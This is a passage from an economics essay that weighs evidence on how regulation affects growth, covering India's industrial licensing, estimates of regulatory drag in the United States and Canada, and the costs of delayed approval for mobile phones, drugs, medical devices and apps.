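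The last row depends on how materials are counted. A factory's sales include the cost of the materials it buys, which was about two thirds of sales in the data Harrison and colleagues used. National output counts only the value the factory adds. If the freed factories made 22% more goods from the same workers, machines and materials, all of the extra output would be added value, and the national gain would be three times as large. Chari's model leaves out materials, so it does not settle which version is right.

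The true gain could also be larger because the half-percent figure leaves out any effect of the 1985 easing of licensing for all industries. Chari compares freed industries with the rest, and the easing applied to both. Output in the industries that still needed licences rose by almost half between 1985 and 1988, then fell by about a quarter over the next three years. Nobody can tell from these swings how much the easing contributed.

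The figure also omits spillovers to other parts of the economy, which can be large. *The Reservation Laws in India and the Misallocation of Production Factors* (García-Santana and Pijoan-Mas, 2014) uses data for 2001 to model the end of small-firm reservation, a policy separate from licensing. The reserved products made up 4% of national output. In the model, ending reservation raises output per worker by 6.8% in manufacturing and 2% in the whole economy. Much of the benefit comes through investment. Manufactured goods make up 71% of India's investment spending but only 13% of its consumption spending, so cheaper manufactured goods make it cheaper to equip farms, shops and offices.

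This is a simulation, but there is also some direct evidence of what happened after the rules ended. Balasundharam (2018), in *Bottlenecks versus ripple effects*, studied the removal of limits on firm size in the 2000s and found that productivity rose both among the freed firms and in the markets that supplied them or bought from them.

Chari's data end in 1991, when new firms had only recently begun to arrive and the larger wave of delicensing was just starting. The table's 2% for all registered manufacturing is a rough estimate of the direct gain if that wave had been as successful as the first, but Harrison and colleagues found no sign that it was. If the freed industries were already growing faster before 1985, even half a percent may be too high.

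### Growth that began before delicensing

India's economy sped up before the government began large-scale delicensing, so delicensing cannot have started the acceleration. Rodrik and Subramanian (2005), in *From "Hindu Growth" to Productivity Surge*, date the increase in productivity growth to around 1980, five years before the first large wave of delicensing and more than a decade before the reforms of 1991. ("Hindu growth" is a nickname for India's slow growth in the decades after independence.)

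Rodrik and Subramanian ruled out trade reform, government spending, better conditions abroad and better harvests as causes of India's faster growth. The 2004 version of their paper also rejected liberalisation within India, which would include the easing of industrial controls. They argued that the cause was a change in the government's attitude in the early 1980s, when it became friendlier to existing companies without doing much to help new ones or consumers. They thought this small shift could have a large effect because India was producing far less than it could have.

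Attitudes are hard to measure, so much of the support for this explanation comes from ruling out others. Licensing may still have mattered under this explanation. A government that wanted to help existing companies could approve their applications more readily or overlook production above the licensed limit, and an industry would benefit without ever being formally delicensed. If so, some of the benefit came before the formal reforms, and studies that measure gains only from 1985 would miss it.

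Rodrik and Subramanian also give some credit to the licensing era, because the registered manufacturing that India had built up over the previous decades played an important part in the acceleration. Their account is therefore consistent with the view that planning created factories and that controls later stopped firms from using them fully.

Other researchers put the turning point later. Chari cites work that finds total factor productivity recovering at about the time of the 1985 reform, and Bollard and colleagues find the speed-up in large factories in the early 1990s. The two dates are not fully comparable, since the first is for the whole economy and the second only for manufacturing plants, but the choice of date still affects how much credit each reform receives. If growth rises by one percentage point for ten years, the economy ends up about 10% larger than it would otherwise have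 been, which is roughly twenty times the direct gain from the 1985 reform. Delicensing would need very large spillovers to account for a change of that size.

### Why manufacturing stayed weak after 1991

The economist Nitin Desai argues in Business Standard's *Post-1991 reforms left India short on manufacturing, growth and jobs* (2026) that Indian manufacturing did not surge after licensing ended. If he is right, licensing was probably not the main thing holding back Indian industry. Manufacturing's share of the economy rose from about 12% in 1950–51 to 18–19% by the mid-1990s, stayed there until 2010–11, and then fell to 14% by 2024–25. India and China had similar shares in the early 1990s, but China's manufacturing output is now nearly ten times India's.

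Desai's figures show that delicensing did not make India an industrial economy like China, but it could still have raised manufacturing output. When manufacturing's share of the economy is steady, manufacturing is growing as fast as everything else, so it speeds up when the whole economy does. Desai also measures the share in current prices, which can understate growth in output because manufactured goods in many countries become cheaper relative to services as factories become more efficient. The decline in the share began about twenty years after the main reform, so it is hard to blame on anything the government did in 1991.

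Desai notes that large conglomerates such as Reliance and Adani expanded enormously after delicensing, often into low- and medium-technology businesses and sometimes with direct government support. He contrasts them with China's specialised exporters, many of which were new companies. This fits Alfaro and Chari's finding that large established firms remained dominant after delicensing. Desai thinks that opening banking and finance to private companies did more for private business than delicensing did, and that the most important change after 1991 was the growth of software exports, which owed much to the easing of rules on computer imports in 1983.

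Other controls on industry also survived delicensing. In 2002 the government still reserved 823 products for small firms, and it removed most of them from the list only over the next eight years. García-Santana and Pijoan-Mas cite an estimate that an efficient shirt factory needs 500 sewing machines, while Indian plants producing for the home market had an average of 20. Making labour-intensive goods like shirts was an obvious way to develop large-scale manufacturing, but for a decade after 1991 the rules kept large firms from making many of these goods.

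Some firms may also choose to keep each plant small. Anand, Subramanian and Thomas, in *Multiplying Multi-Plants and Large Plant Size*, find that Indian companies often split their production among several plants, partly to spread political and regulatory risk. Licences no longer limit the size of these companies, but by splitting production they give up some of the savings of a single large factory.

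## Estimates of the drag from accumulated rules

The Indian studies cover one kind of rule and a small part of one economy. To estimate the effect of regulation on a whole country, economists have counted all its rules and tested whether growth slowed as the count rose. Their estimates of the drag range from about 0.1 percentage points a year in Canada to 2 points in the United States. Some AI policy proposals cite another American estimate, 0.8 points. These studies all link more rules to slower growth, but they do not establish how much of the slowdown the rules caused, and the largest estimates are not believable.

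### Counting rules

The simplest measure of the stock of American federal rules is the length of the Code of Federal Regulations, which contains every rule in force. Dawson and Seater (2008), in *Federal Regulation and Aggregate Economic Growth*, counted 19,335 pages in 1949 and 134,261 in 2005. These counts involve judgement. The government's own figure for 1950 is 9,745, about half of Dawson and Seater's count for 1949. They adjusted for changes in typeface and page size, and used supplements to reconstruct the years before 1969, when the government did not reprint the whole code annually.

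RegData, a project of the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, instead uses software to count terms that usually create a duty or a ban: "shall", "must", "may not", "prohibited" and "required" (Coffey and McLaughlin 2022, *Regulation and Economic Growth*). It found 405,647 of these restrictions in federal rules in 1970 and 1,076,892 in October 2019.

The software then estimates the probability that each part of the code concerns each industry. It learns each industry's vocabulary from government documents that officials have already labelled with industry codes. If a part contains 200 restrictions and has a 60% probability of concerning airlines, it adds 120 to the airlines' total. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the software scored 0.98 for air transport but 0.54 for food shops. Coffey and McLaughlin dropped trucking, restaurants and most kinds of shop from part of their analysis because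 the scores were too low.

The choice of measure affects how fast regulation seems to have grown. According to the White House's *How Deregulation Can Increase Economic Growth*, the code's page count rose 160% between 1975 and 2016 while its restrictions rose 107%. Canadian measures disagree about the direction as well as the speed. *Regulatory Accumulation, Business Dynamism and Economic Growth in Canada* compares three of them:

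| Measure | What it covers | Change |
|---|---|---|
| KPMG and Transport Canada | All federal requirements, including permissions and paperwork | up 37%, 2006–21 |
| RegData | Restrictive words in federal rules | up 18%, 2006–21 |
| OECD index | Limits on competition in seven industries, such as gas, rail and air travel | down 13%, 2006–18 |

All three could be right. Canada, for example, opened its airline market to more domestic carriers while adding rules on safety and the treatment of customers.

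A word count would also have understated the effect of the License Raj, because India's central rule, that nobody could open a large factory without permission, fits in one sentence. Word counts are better at measuring a gradual build-up of ordinary rules than the effect of one sweeping restriction.

### The American estimate of 0.8 points

Bentley Coffey, Patrick McLaughlin and Pietro Peretto produced the 0.8-point figure in *The Cumulative Cost of Regulations*, which appeared as a working paper in 2016 and in an academic journal in 2020. They used RegData's counts for 22 American industries from 1977 to 2012. The estimate takes four steps:

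1. They begin with a theory in which growth comes from firms investing to improve their products and lower their costs. Rules can change how much firms invest and how much they gain from it.
2. From the theory they derive an equation for each industry's output, in which the industry's count of restrictions can enter in several ways.
3. They fit the equation to the data. If industries grew more slowly than expected when their restrictions increased, the fitted equation attributes the shortfall to the rules.
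4. They run the fitted equation again with every industry's count held at its 1980 level, and add the industries together.

In this counterfactual, the economy grows about 0.8 percentage points a year faster and is nearly 25% larger by 2012. The difference is about $4 trillion, or $13,000 per person.

The two headline numbers do not quite match. An extra 0.8 points of growth a year for 32 years compounds to about 29%, while a gap of 25% needs only 0.7 points a year. Adding 0.8 points 32 times without compounding gives 25.6%, which may explain the mismatch. The discrepancy is small compared with the other uncertainties. People also misread the 25%. If the economy could have been 25% larger, it was 20% smaller than it could have been.

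The theory behind the 0.8-point estimate matters more than the arithmetic. In that theory, a lasting discouragement to investment can lower the growth rate for as long as it continues, which is not true in the kind of theory Jones defends. Over three decades, an effect on the growth rate and a slow-moving effect on the level of output could look much alike, so the data give little help in deciding whether to project the 0.8 points forward.

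Coffey, McLaughlin and Peretto also used industry-level data, so they could not control for differences between firms in management or technology. Statistics Canada gives this as one reason its own estimate, which controls for fixed differences between firms, is much smaller.

### Larger estimates from page counts

John Dawson and John Seater also used a theory of Peretto's, so the two best-known American estimates share some assumptions. They applied it to the whole economy and measured regulation by the length of the Code of Federal Regulations. Their 2013 journal article estimated that regulation slowed growth by about 2 percentage points a year between 1949 and 2005. The John Locke Foundation's *How big is big?* quotes their calculation that if the code had stayed at its 1949 length, American output in 2011 would have been $53.9 trillion instead of $15.1 trillion, or about 3.6 times as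 large.

That would have been about $173,000 for every American, compared with an actual figure of about $48,000. The economy would have had to grow about 5.5% a year for six decades to reach that level. South Korea and Taiwan have kept up such rates for long periods, but they started poor and could adopt machines and methods that richer countries already had. The United States was already among the richest countries in 1949. Other rich countries have regulated in different ways and to different degrees since then. If rules were this costly, some of those countries should by now be several times richer than the United States, but none is.

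The estimate also changed greatly between versions of the research. The last column of the table shows actual output as a share of what it would have been if rules had stayed as they were at the start of the period.

| Version | Period | Drag on yearly growth | Actual output as a share of the counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 draft | 1949–1999 | about 0.2 points | 90% |
| 2008 draft | 1949–2005 | about 1 point | 56% |
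| 2013 article | 1949–2005 | about 2 points | 28% (in 2011) |
| 2019 update | 1949–2016 | 1.4 points | about 39% |

The 90% comes from the 2005 draft and implies a drag of 0.2 points. The 39% comes from compounding 1.4 points for 67 years. Both versions used similar page counts, so most of the change must come from the equations. Dawson and Seater (2005), in *Regulation and the Macroeconomy*, used a general statistical model, and they later switched to an equation derived from growth theory. If reasonable changes in method can move an estimate tenfold, the data do not determine the answer.

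The model also has few data to fit. It lets regulation and taxes affect growth in many ways and with various delays, then searches for the best-fitting combination. Dawson (2020), in *Regulation and Productivity Growth*, acknowledges that the search could have estimated up to 46 parameters, and that the chosen equation for productivity in 2013 had 23. It was fitted to 57 years of data. An equation with that many parameters can fit a short series closely without identifying what caused the changes in it.

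Dawson's update added 11 years of data and used a simpler equation with 15 parameters. It cut the estimated drag on total factor productivity by about half, from 1.95 percentage points a year to 1. The 2013 article had offered regulation as an explanation for the sharp slowdown in American productivity growth in the 1970s. According to Dawson, however, that article's estimates implied that the drag eased during the slowdown, and only the update's estimates show it growing.

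Productivity growth slowed again from the early 2000s, although the regulatory code was growing noticeably more slowly than during the first slowdown. Dawson suggests that accumulated rules may hold back productivity even when new ones are added more slowly. That could be true, but if both fast and slow growth in rules can explain weak productivity, the theory is hard to test with a single country's history.

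### Canadian estimates

Statistics Canada used much more data, with more than four million observations between 2006 and 2019. It compared individual firms' growth over three-year periods with the number of regulatory requirements in their industries. Its headline loss of 1.7 points is a total for 2006–21, or about 0.1 points a year.

But the total may be too low, judging by Statistics Canada's own regression, in which a 1% increase in requirements lowers a firm's growth over the next three years by 0.131 points. The agency divided this by three to get a yearly figure of 0.044, then multiplied by the 38.8% rise in requirements to get its total of 1.7 points. This counts only one year of a three-year effect. Counting all three years gives a loss of about 5%, or 0.3 points a year.

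Another of the agency's results suggests that the loss then stops growing, which would make it a level effect. A 1% increase in requirements lowered growth by 0.121 points over two years, almost as much as over three. If rules permanently lowered the growth rate, the three-year loss should have been about 50% larger than the two-year loss. The comparison is rough because each estimate has a margin of error.

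Most of the lost output came from firms employing fewer people. Over three years, 1% more requirements lowered employment growth by 0.110 points and growth in output per worker by only 0.019. Workers whom one firm does not hire can often find jobs elsewhere, in which case the country loses less output than the firms do. The method that gives a total effect of 1.7 points on output over the whole period gives 0.4 points for output per worker. This fits poorly with the American theory, in which rules do harm mainly by holding back productivity.

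The Canadian regression has a further weakness. It compares each firm with itself in other years and controls for the business cycle, but not for other changes that affected all firms in a given year. Requirements rose in almost every year, so the estimate may include the effects of anything else that slowed Canadian firms over the period. It may also include the effect of aging, since firms tend to grow quickly when young and slowly later, and each firm in the data aged as the rules accumulated.

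British Columbia is a rare example of a government that cut its rules sharply. According to Coffey and McLaughlin, the provincial government elected in 2001 promised to reduce the regulatory burden by a third in three years. Officials counted 330,812 requirements and had to remove two for each one they added. After three years, the total had fallen 37%. Some of the old rules had set the size of television screens in bars and the number of par-4 holes on golf courses.

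British Columbia's economy grew 2.6% a year between 1994 and 2001, compared with 3.9% for Canada as a whole. In the five years after the reform began, it outgrew the country by an average of 1.1 percentage points. Using difference-in-differences, Coffey and McLaughlin found that the province's growth rate rose by about 25% relative to other provinces. Across industries, they found that a 1% increase in restrictions was associated with 0.028 points less growth a year. At that rate, a 36% cut would raise growth by about 1 point a year.

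The government also cut taxes at the same time. It lowered personal income tax rates by 25% and abolished the sales tax on production machinery and a tax on the capital of most companies. Coffey and McLaughlin compared industries partly to separate the two reforms, because industries that lost more rules should have gained more if cutting rules was what helped. But they had no data on British Columbia's rules between 1997 and 2003, so they could not follow the first two years of cuts. Their data for Ontario, the comparison province in this part of the study, begin in 2004. Concern about the weak economy had also helped bring the new government to power, and weak economies often recover whoever governs them.

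The two Canadian studies got similar coefficients, but one treats the drag as a level effect and the other as a growth effect, and this choice affects the results more than anything in the data. Statistics Canada estimated that 1% more rules lowers yearly growth by 0.044 points, and Coffey and McLaughlin estimated 0.028. Both multiplied their coefficient by the change in rules. Statistics Canada treated the result as a total for fifteen years, while Coffey and McLaughlin treated it as a change in growth every year. British Columbia's cut in rules would have raised output by about 1% in all under the first interpretation and by more than 10% within a decade under the second.

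### Comparisons between countries

Djankov and colleagues found a 2.3-point gap between the best and worst quarters of countries, but they scored countries on what the rules required of a business, not on how many rules there were. A government could add hundreds of safety rules without making it harder to start a company or enforce a contract, and its score would not change. Their result is therefore weak evidence about the effect of accumulation, though people often cite it alongside the American estimates.

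The scores came from the World Bank's *Doing Business* project. The bank stopped publishing the reports in 2021, after reviews found irregularities in the data for China in the 2018 edition and for Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Azerbaijan in the 2020 edition. Djankov and colleagues used data from more than a decade earlier, so the irregularities do not directly affect their estimate, but they show how much the scores depended on the judgement of staff whom governments had reason to lobby.

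The timing is a bigger problem for the estimate. The bank published its first scores in 2003, and Djankov and colleagues compared early scores with growth between 1993 and 2002, so they were using rules from the end of a decade to explain growth during it. Countries that grew quickly may have reformed along the way. The scores also describe what the law requires of a standard firm, which can differ a great deal from what officials demand in practice.

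### Whether the rules caused the slow growth

Ideally, a study of whether rules slow growth would use rules that changed for reasons unrelated to the economy, such as a court striking down one industry's rules on a technicality. None of the American estimates uses such a change. Coffey, McLaughlin and Peretto rely on differences between industries and years, and Dawson and Seater rely on changes in one country over time. In both cases, something else could have affected both rules and growth.

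Dawson and Seater tried to deal with this by using a Granger-causality test, which checked whether past changes in the page count helped to predict output beyond what past output could predict, and whether the reverse was true. In their 2005 draft, changes in regulation helped to predict output, productivity and investment, and none of these helped to predict regulation. The results for the capital stock were less clear, and they conflicted with the result for investment, even though investment adds to the capital stock. With four years of past data, capital predicted regulation, and with six, neither predicted the other. They learned little from tests on the separate subject areas of the code, because there were about 50 areas and 50 years of data.

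Even a clear result would show only that new rules tend to precede slower growth, not that they cause it. Governments may write rules when they see trouble coming, or the same event may lead to both new rules and slower growth, but at different speeds. After the 2008 financial crisis, for example, governments wrote many new rules for banks that were already lending less. A comparison of industries would attribute banking's weak growth to those rules.

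Growth may also lead to more rules. A richer country has more products and industries to regulate, and its people may be willing to pay more for safety and clean air. The federal code grew about seven-fold between 1949 and 2005, and the Cato Institute, which favours less regulation, notes that American output did too, so by this measure regulation per dollar of output did not change. But Cato also points out that the code leaves out state and local rules, which would add to the total.

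If growth leads to more rules, the simple correlation between the two should be positive, and studies that ignore this would tend to understate the drag. Rules adopted after a crisis would bias estimates in the opposite direction. Nobody has shown which bias is larger.

One way to test the theory behind these estimates is to look for the intermediate harms it predicts. The rates at which American firms open, hire and close have been declining for decades, and accumulated regulation is an obvious possible cause. The economist Michael Mandel, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Federal Regulation Is Not the Cause of Declining Dynamism* (2018), compares rules to pebbles thrown into a stream, where one does nothing but a hundred can dam it. On this view, rules could do harm in total even if each one passed a cost-benefit test.

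Goldschlag and Tabarrok (2018), in *Is regulation to blame for the decline in American entrepreneurship?*, used RegData to test whether accumulated rules caused the decline in business dynamism. If rules were the cause, industries with more rules, or faster growth in rules, should have lost more dynamism. They found no significant link between regulation and the rates at which new workplaces opened or jobs appeared and disappeared, and concluded that rising federal regulation could not explain the decline.

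By contrast, James Bailey and Diana Thomas reported in 2017, also using RegData, that more heavily regulated industries had fewer new firms and slower hiring. Statistics Canada linked more requirements to less entry and to an exit rate about a twentieth lower. None of the evidence on entry directly contradicts the 0.8-point estimate, because rules could reduce investment by existing firms without keeping new ones out. But reduced entry is one of the main ways rules are supposed to slow growth, and the US evidence for it is mixed.

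### What the counts leave out

Critics on both sides object that counting restrictions treats them all as equal. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Does Regulation Hurt Innovation?* compares a rule that makes a firm hang up a poster, which might cost a dollar a year, with one that makes power plants install scrubbers, which might cost billions, though each adds one to the total. The institute, which campaigns for less regulation, used this point to cast doubt on Goldschlag and Tabarrok's finding of no effect, but it applies equally to studies that use RegData and find a large effect.

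Dawson and Seater give two reasons for using a count to measure regulation. First, when there are many rules of many kinds, the total should roughly track the overall burden, just as the total value of a country's machines is a useful measure even though the machines differ. Second, a meaningless count should not predict output as well as theirs did. The first argument is reasonable if the mix of rules stays about the same over time. The second is weaker because almost anything that grew steadily after 1949 will be correlated with something in the American economy.

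Counts also don't measure how strictly officials enforce the rules. Dawson and Seater looked for data on court cases and enforcement budgets and found nothing usable, so they assumed that enforcement did not vary with the amount of regulation. Enforcement can fall far short of the written rules. In India, many firms produced several times what their licences allowed while the capacity limits remained law.

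These estimates include some benefits of regulation. A rule that stops a factory from polluting a river raises the factory's costs but lowers those of a brewery downstream, and the studies of whole economies include both effects. They leave out benefits that nobody sells, such as longer lives. The $4 trillion is therefore an estimate of lost output, which is only part of what is needed to decide whether the rules were worth having. Statistics Canada likewise describes its own work as a study of one side of the account.

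### Who produced the estimates

Much of the American evidence comes from organisations that want less regulation. The Mercatus Center produces the RegData counts and described the 0.8-point estimate as a study for the centre, where McLaughlin was a senior research fellow. Mercatus has received funding from foundations linked to the industrialist Charles Koch, a prominent critic of government regulation.

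In 2017 the White House Council of Economic Advisers' *The Growth Potential of Deregulation* gave the 0.8 figure in its summary as the drag from excessive regulation. The study behind that figure had estimated the effect of all rules added since 1980, without judging which were excessive. A sceptical post on the economics blog Econbrowser, *A Curiously Non-Quantitative Assessment of Deregulation Effects on Economic Growth* (2017), called the report's sources "a funny choice of citations". More recently, Beach and Sheppard's *Reducing Regulations Produces Strong Economic Growth Responses* (2025), published by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, used RegData to simulate a ten-year freeze on new rules and found significant gains. It relies on the same kind of count, so the objections to counting still apply.

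Industry has also paid for estimates. According to The Regulatory Review, the Congressional Research Service used a 2014 report for the National Association of Manufacturers as its example when it warned about estimates of the total cost of regulation.

Funding does not neatly predict the results, however. Dawson and Seater, who produced the largest American estimate, worked at two public universities in North Carolina. Tabarrok, who found no link between rules and declining dynamism, holds a chair at Mercatus. The smallest estimate comes from Canada's national statistics agency, which used a measure that the consulting firm KPMG developed with the transport ministry. Mercatus publishes the RegData counts for anyone to use, so Goldschlag and Tabarrok could use them to test a claim that many people at the centre would have expected to hold.

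## What approval rules did to the spread of new technologies

Economy-wide counts of regulations combine thousands of rules, whereas a control on releasing AI models would hold back one technology. Closer precedents are rules that delayed a single product or type of product, such as mobile telephones, drugs, medical devices and phone apps. Economists have estimated the losses from some of these delays at tens of billions of dollars a year. Growth figures omit most of this loss because it consists of what buyers would have gained beyond the price.

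### Valuing a delayed product

Consumer surplus is the difference between the most a buyer would pay for something and its price. Suppose a new service costs $10 a month and has a million subscribers, and demand falls steadily as the price rises, reaching zero at $30. Subscribers' gains then range from almost nothing to almost $20 a month and average $10, for a total of $120 million a year. If a regulator keeps the service off the market, buyers lose all of this, just as they would if it cost $30. Hausman (1997), in *Valuing the Effect of Regulation on New Services in Telecommunications*, calls the price at which demand reaches zero the "virtual price", an idea he traces to the economist John Hicks.

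The cost of a delay also depends on how buyers behave once it ends. Suppose the service would have had 200,000 subscribers in its first year, 600,000 in its second and a million from then on. The table shows the yearly surplus, in millions of dollars, with and without a one-year delay.

| Year | No delay | Delay, then the same gradual adoption | Delay, then buyers catch up at once |
|---|---|---|---|
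| 1 | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 72 | 24 | 72 |
| 3 | 120 | 72 | 120 |
| 4 | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| Total lost | | 120 | 24 |

If adoption follows the same path a year late, buyers lose a full year of the mature service, even though the first year was worth only $24 million. Either way, the market recovers by the fourth year, but buyers never get back what they missed. Losses continue indefinitely only if the delay stops development of the product altogether.

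Substitutes reduce the loss. If an equally good rival service cost $15, nobody would pay more than $15 for the new one, and the yearly surplus would fall from $120 million to about $52 million.

The calculation leaves out sellers' profits, any harm that the wait prevents, and inventions that firms abandon because they expect similar delays. It also relies on guesses about buyers who would pay far more than the market price, since economists rarely see prices that high. The economist Ariel Pakes, commenting on Hausman's paper, warned that assumptions therefore matter more here than in ordinary studies of demand.

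### Mobile telephones in the United States

AT&T, then the dominant American telephone company, had invented cellular telephones and could have begun service in the early 1970s. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which allocates radio frequencies, could not decide who should provide it. AT&T argued that one company in each city could use the frequencies most efficiently. Its would-be rivals wanted the FCC to bar it, because mobile phones might one day compete with AT&T's monopoly on local calls. The FCC eventually chose two operators per city, and service began in Chicago in late 1983. By then, consumers in Japan and Scandinavia had mobile service, using equipment that AT&T had invented. Hausman attributes a delay of seven to ten years to the FCC's indecision.

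To value the loss, Hausman collected prices and subscriber numbers for the 30 largest American metropolitan areas from 1989 to 1993. He found that a 10% higher price reduced subscriptions by about 5%, and estimated that consumers gained $49.8 billion a year from mobile service, with a wide margin of error. He then estimated what they would have gained in 1983 if the service had already existed for ten years. With the prices and demand of 1994, the gain was again $49.8 billion. It fell to $33.5 billion if prices were 50% higher, and to $16.7 billion if demand was also half as large. All figures are in 1994 dollars.

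Jeffrey Rohlfs, Charles Jackson and Tracey Kelley estimated in 1991 that a ten-year delay cost the United States about $85 billion in total. Kwerel and Williams, in *Moving toward a Market for Spectrum*, give the figure as more than $86 billion. Hausman's total was close to $100 billion. That averages about $10 billion a year, well below his figures for 1983, as one would expect if few people bought the expensive early phones.

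Hausman's lowest estimate of the yearly gain in the 1990s, $31.2 billion, needs a correction. He first got $24.2 billion by treating demand as a straight line. He raised that figure because it seemed to imply that nobody would pay more than $97 a month, and some customers were paying $125. But with an average bill of about $49 and demand this insensitive to price, the straight line reaches zero at about $145 a month. The $97 appears to be the gap between that price and the average bill, which makes the adjustment unnecessary.

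Pakes disliked much of Hausman's method but found the lower figure believable, and called a loss of around $20 billion "staggering". Gregory Rosston, then the FCC's deputy chief economist, questioned whether consumers could have benefited nearly as much in 1983. A handset cost $2,600 that year and $250 in 1991, so prices ten years earlier would have been far more than 50% higher. Hausman spread the cost of a phone over three years, which for a $2,600 handset comes to $72 a month before any calls. Earlier production would have brought costs down sooner, but probably not by enough to close the gap. Hausman's evidence is better on what mobile service was worth in the 1990s than on what Americans lost in 1983. That loss was probably near the bottom of his range or below it.

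The delay did no obvious lasting damage. Subscriptions grew 25–35% a year and reached 42 million by the end of 1996. The delay did not improve safety, since the dispute was about who would get the frequencies, but it may have increased competition. Rosston pointed out that FCC decisions in 1974 and 1975 would have given each city a single operator, so an earlier start could have led to a monopoly in each.

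### Drugs after the 1962 efficacy rules

In 1962 the US Congress began to require drug companies to prove that a new drug was effective as well as safe before the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) would approve it. The average number of new drugs fell from about 50 a year in 1955–60 to 17 a year in 1965–70, according to a Cato Institute article. Developing a drug took a couple of years in the early 1960s and most of a decade by the mid-1970s. By 1976 it cost about $24 million, at least ten times as much as before.

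The economist Sam Peltzman published the best-known estimate of the cost in 1973. According to the Becker Friedman Institute, he compared what consumers gained when the rules kept ineffective drugs off the market with what they lost when effective drugs never arrived. According to Reason's *Spotlight* (1976), he found that the rules halved the number of new drugs, doubled the cost of developing one, and left the share of ineffective drugs unchanged. He put their net cost at $300–400 million a year in preventable sickness and death, plus $50 million in higher prices because fewer drugs competed. Healthcare Economist, a blog, quotes a comparison of the overall loss to a tax of 5–10% on every prescription.

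According to a 1977 Cato Institute essay, policymakers gave work like Peltzman's an "exceedingly chilly reception". McGuire, Nelson and Spavins (1975) commented on his study, *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, in the *Journal of Political Economy*, which had published it.

Defenders of the rules object that many of the missing drugs would not have worked. Consumer surplus is a poor guide to whether they would have, because it measures what doctors and patients believed a drug was worth, and the law existed because they could not easily judge that. By 1984, the FDA's review of drugs approved between 1938 and 1962 had found 1,051 of 3,443 products, or about 30%, ineffective. If the same was true of the missing drugs, around 70% of them would still have helped patients. The objection therefore reduces Peltzman's estimate of the loss but does not eliminate it, unless the ineffective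 drugs would also have done serious harm or led patients to forgo treatments that worked.

His before-and-after comparison is also weak because it had no comparison group of drugs outside the rules. If chemists were also running out of easy discoveries in the 1960s, his estimate of the law's effect would wrongly include part of that decline.

Peltzman also considered rare disasters such as thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly outside the United States. According to Reason, he estimated that two more years of testing might prevent a disaster of this kind and save about $100 million. He thought the extra testing was at least as likely to delay a breakthrough such as streptomycin, the first effective drug for tuberculosis, at a cost of around $1 billion. The comparison is reasonable within limits, but thalidomide is weak evidence for or against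 a rule requiring proof that drugs work, because the FDA had already kept it off the American market under the older safety law.

Some of the loss was permanent, because companies never developed some drugs and the rules kept costs high for later ones. Patients and doctors gained better evidence about the drugs that reached the market, but Peltzman's method could count this benefit only to the extent that it affected demand.

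More recent evidence suggests that the harm from delayed approval depends heavily on the drug. Casey Mulligan's *Peltzman Revisited* found that quicker approval of generic drugs after 2017 brought more producers and lower prices. Easier entry for generics discourages invention, but in his model consumers gained more than they lost. He also found unprecedented net benefits from the accelerated approval of Covid-19 vaccines in 2020, when a delay of even a few months would have done great harm.

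### Medical devices that are the first of their kind

The first company to seek approval for a new kind of medical device waits longer than the next one. Ariel Stern, in *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017), used FDA approvals from 1977 to 2007 to compare the first device in each new category with the second. Approval took 34%, or 7.2 months, longer for the first device, which implies about 28 months rather than 21. She estimated that the extra wait cost at least 7% of the total cost of bringing a high-risk device to market.

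Stern found that approval times had little to do with how new the technology was, and that they fell substantially once the FDA published objective guidelines on what it wanted to see. This suggests that pioneers waited longer partly because nobody had settled what evidence they should submit, rather than because their devices were harder to judge. Small firms were also less likely to be pioneers, which fits the idea that a long wait is hardest on firms with little cash. Some small firms' devices may never have been developed, rather than only delayed.

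She did not measure whether the longer reviews made pioneering devices safer. Rogers (2023), in *Regulating the Innovators*, comes closer to answering that by studying what happened when the FDA relaxed its rules for some established types of device and not others. Where the rules were relaxed, companies introduced more and better technologies, more firms entered and prices fell, and Rogers found no significant rise in serious injuries or deaths. The Cato Institute reports that extending the relaxed rules to about 2,500 types of moderate-risk device would bring benefits of up to $55 billion a year. That estimate is doubtful, because the FDA had reason to choose types it knew to be safe, and the next ones might be riskier. For the same reason, the study is weak evidence about new devices.

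A study of heart stents, which hold arteries open, is more favourable to testing. It compared the United States with the European Union, which required less evidence before sale. American patients got new stents later, but their doctors knew more about which ones worked. The researchers concluded that American requirements were about right for stents and that Europe would have gained from more testing. In their LSE Business Review summary, they warn against extending the result to other products.

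Europe has since tightened its rules. *The European Medical Device Ecosystem*, a 2026 review, reports a median wait of 19–22 months from application to certificate. A substantial share of that time falls before the technical assessment starts or after it ends, so it adds no scrutiny of the device. The figures come from a survey of companies that chose to respond, and the bodies that issue certificates will not have to publish their medians until 2028.

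### Phone apps and European data protection

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts how firms can use personal data and allows fines of up to 4% of annual revenue, but it does not require anyone to get permission before launching an app. It took effect in May 2018, two years after its adoption, and covers any firm that handles the data of people in the EU. The case is therefore a test of how far general rules on conduct can slow a technology without an approval stage.

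Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's store between 2016 and 2019. About a third of the apps disappeared around the time GDPR took effect, and launches of new apps then fell by 47%. The apps that disappeared accounted for only about 3% of use, so the researchers expected the missing launches to matter more. Developers can seldom tell which apps will succeed, so a rule that nearly halves launches also prevents many successes. Launches of apps that reached 100,000 installations within a given time fell by 40%, nearly as much as launches overall.

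In the paper's long-run model, every available app comes from the smaller post-2018 generations. If developers could not predict success at all, consumer surplus would be 32% lower. If their predictions had a correlation of just 0.12 with actual success, which fits the fall in popular apps better, the loss would be 17.5%. The headline figure is fragile because a small change in this one assumption alters it so much.

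Whether the law caused the fall is also in dispute. GDPR applied so widely that the researchers could not find a control group of unaffected apps. In the year after it took effect, 42% of apps by EU developers disappeared, compared with between 38% and 50% in six countries outside the EU. Either the law affected apps worldwide about equally, or something else caused the disappearances. *The Cost of the GDPR for Apps?* (2022), a response from the University of Oxford, argues that the missing control group led the researchers to overestimate the number of exits. It attributes the fall to a large purge of low-quality apps that Google began in December 2017, and adds that Apple's store showed no similar drop in its total number of apps.

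The purge could explain many of the disappearances, but it cannot easily explain why launches also fell by about half in Apple's store. Launches matter more to the estimated loss, so the criticism weakens the claim about exits more than the main conclusion. But launches began to fall before the law took effect. Janßen and colleagues think developers were anticipating it, though a maturing app market could produce the same pattern. A survey of 650 German developers is more direct evidence of an effect. One in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed.

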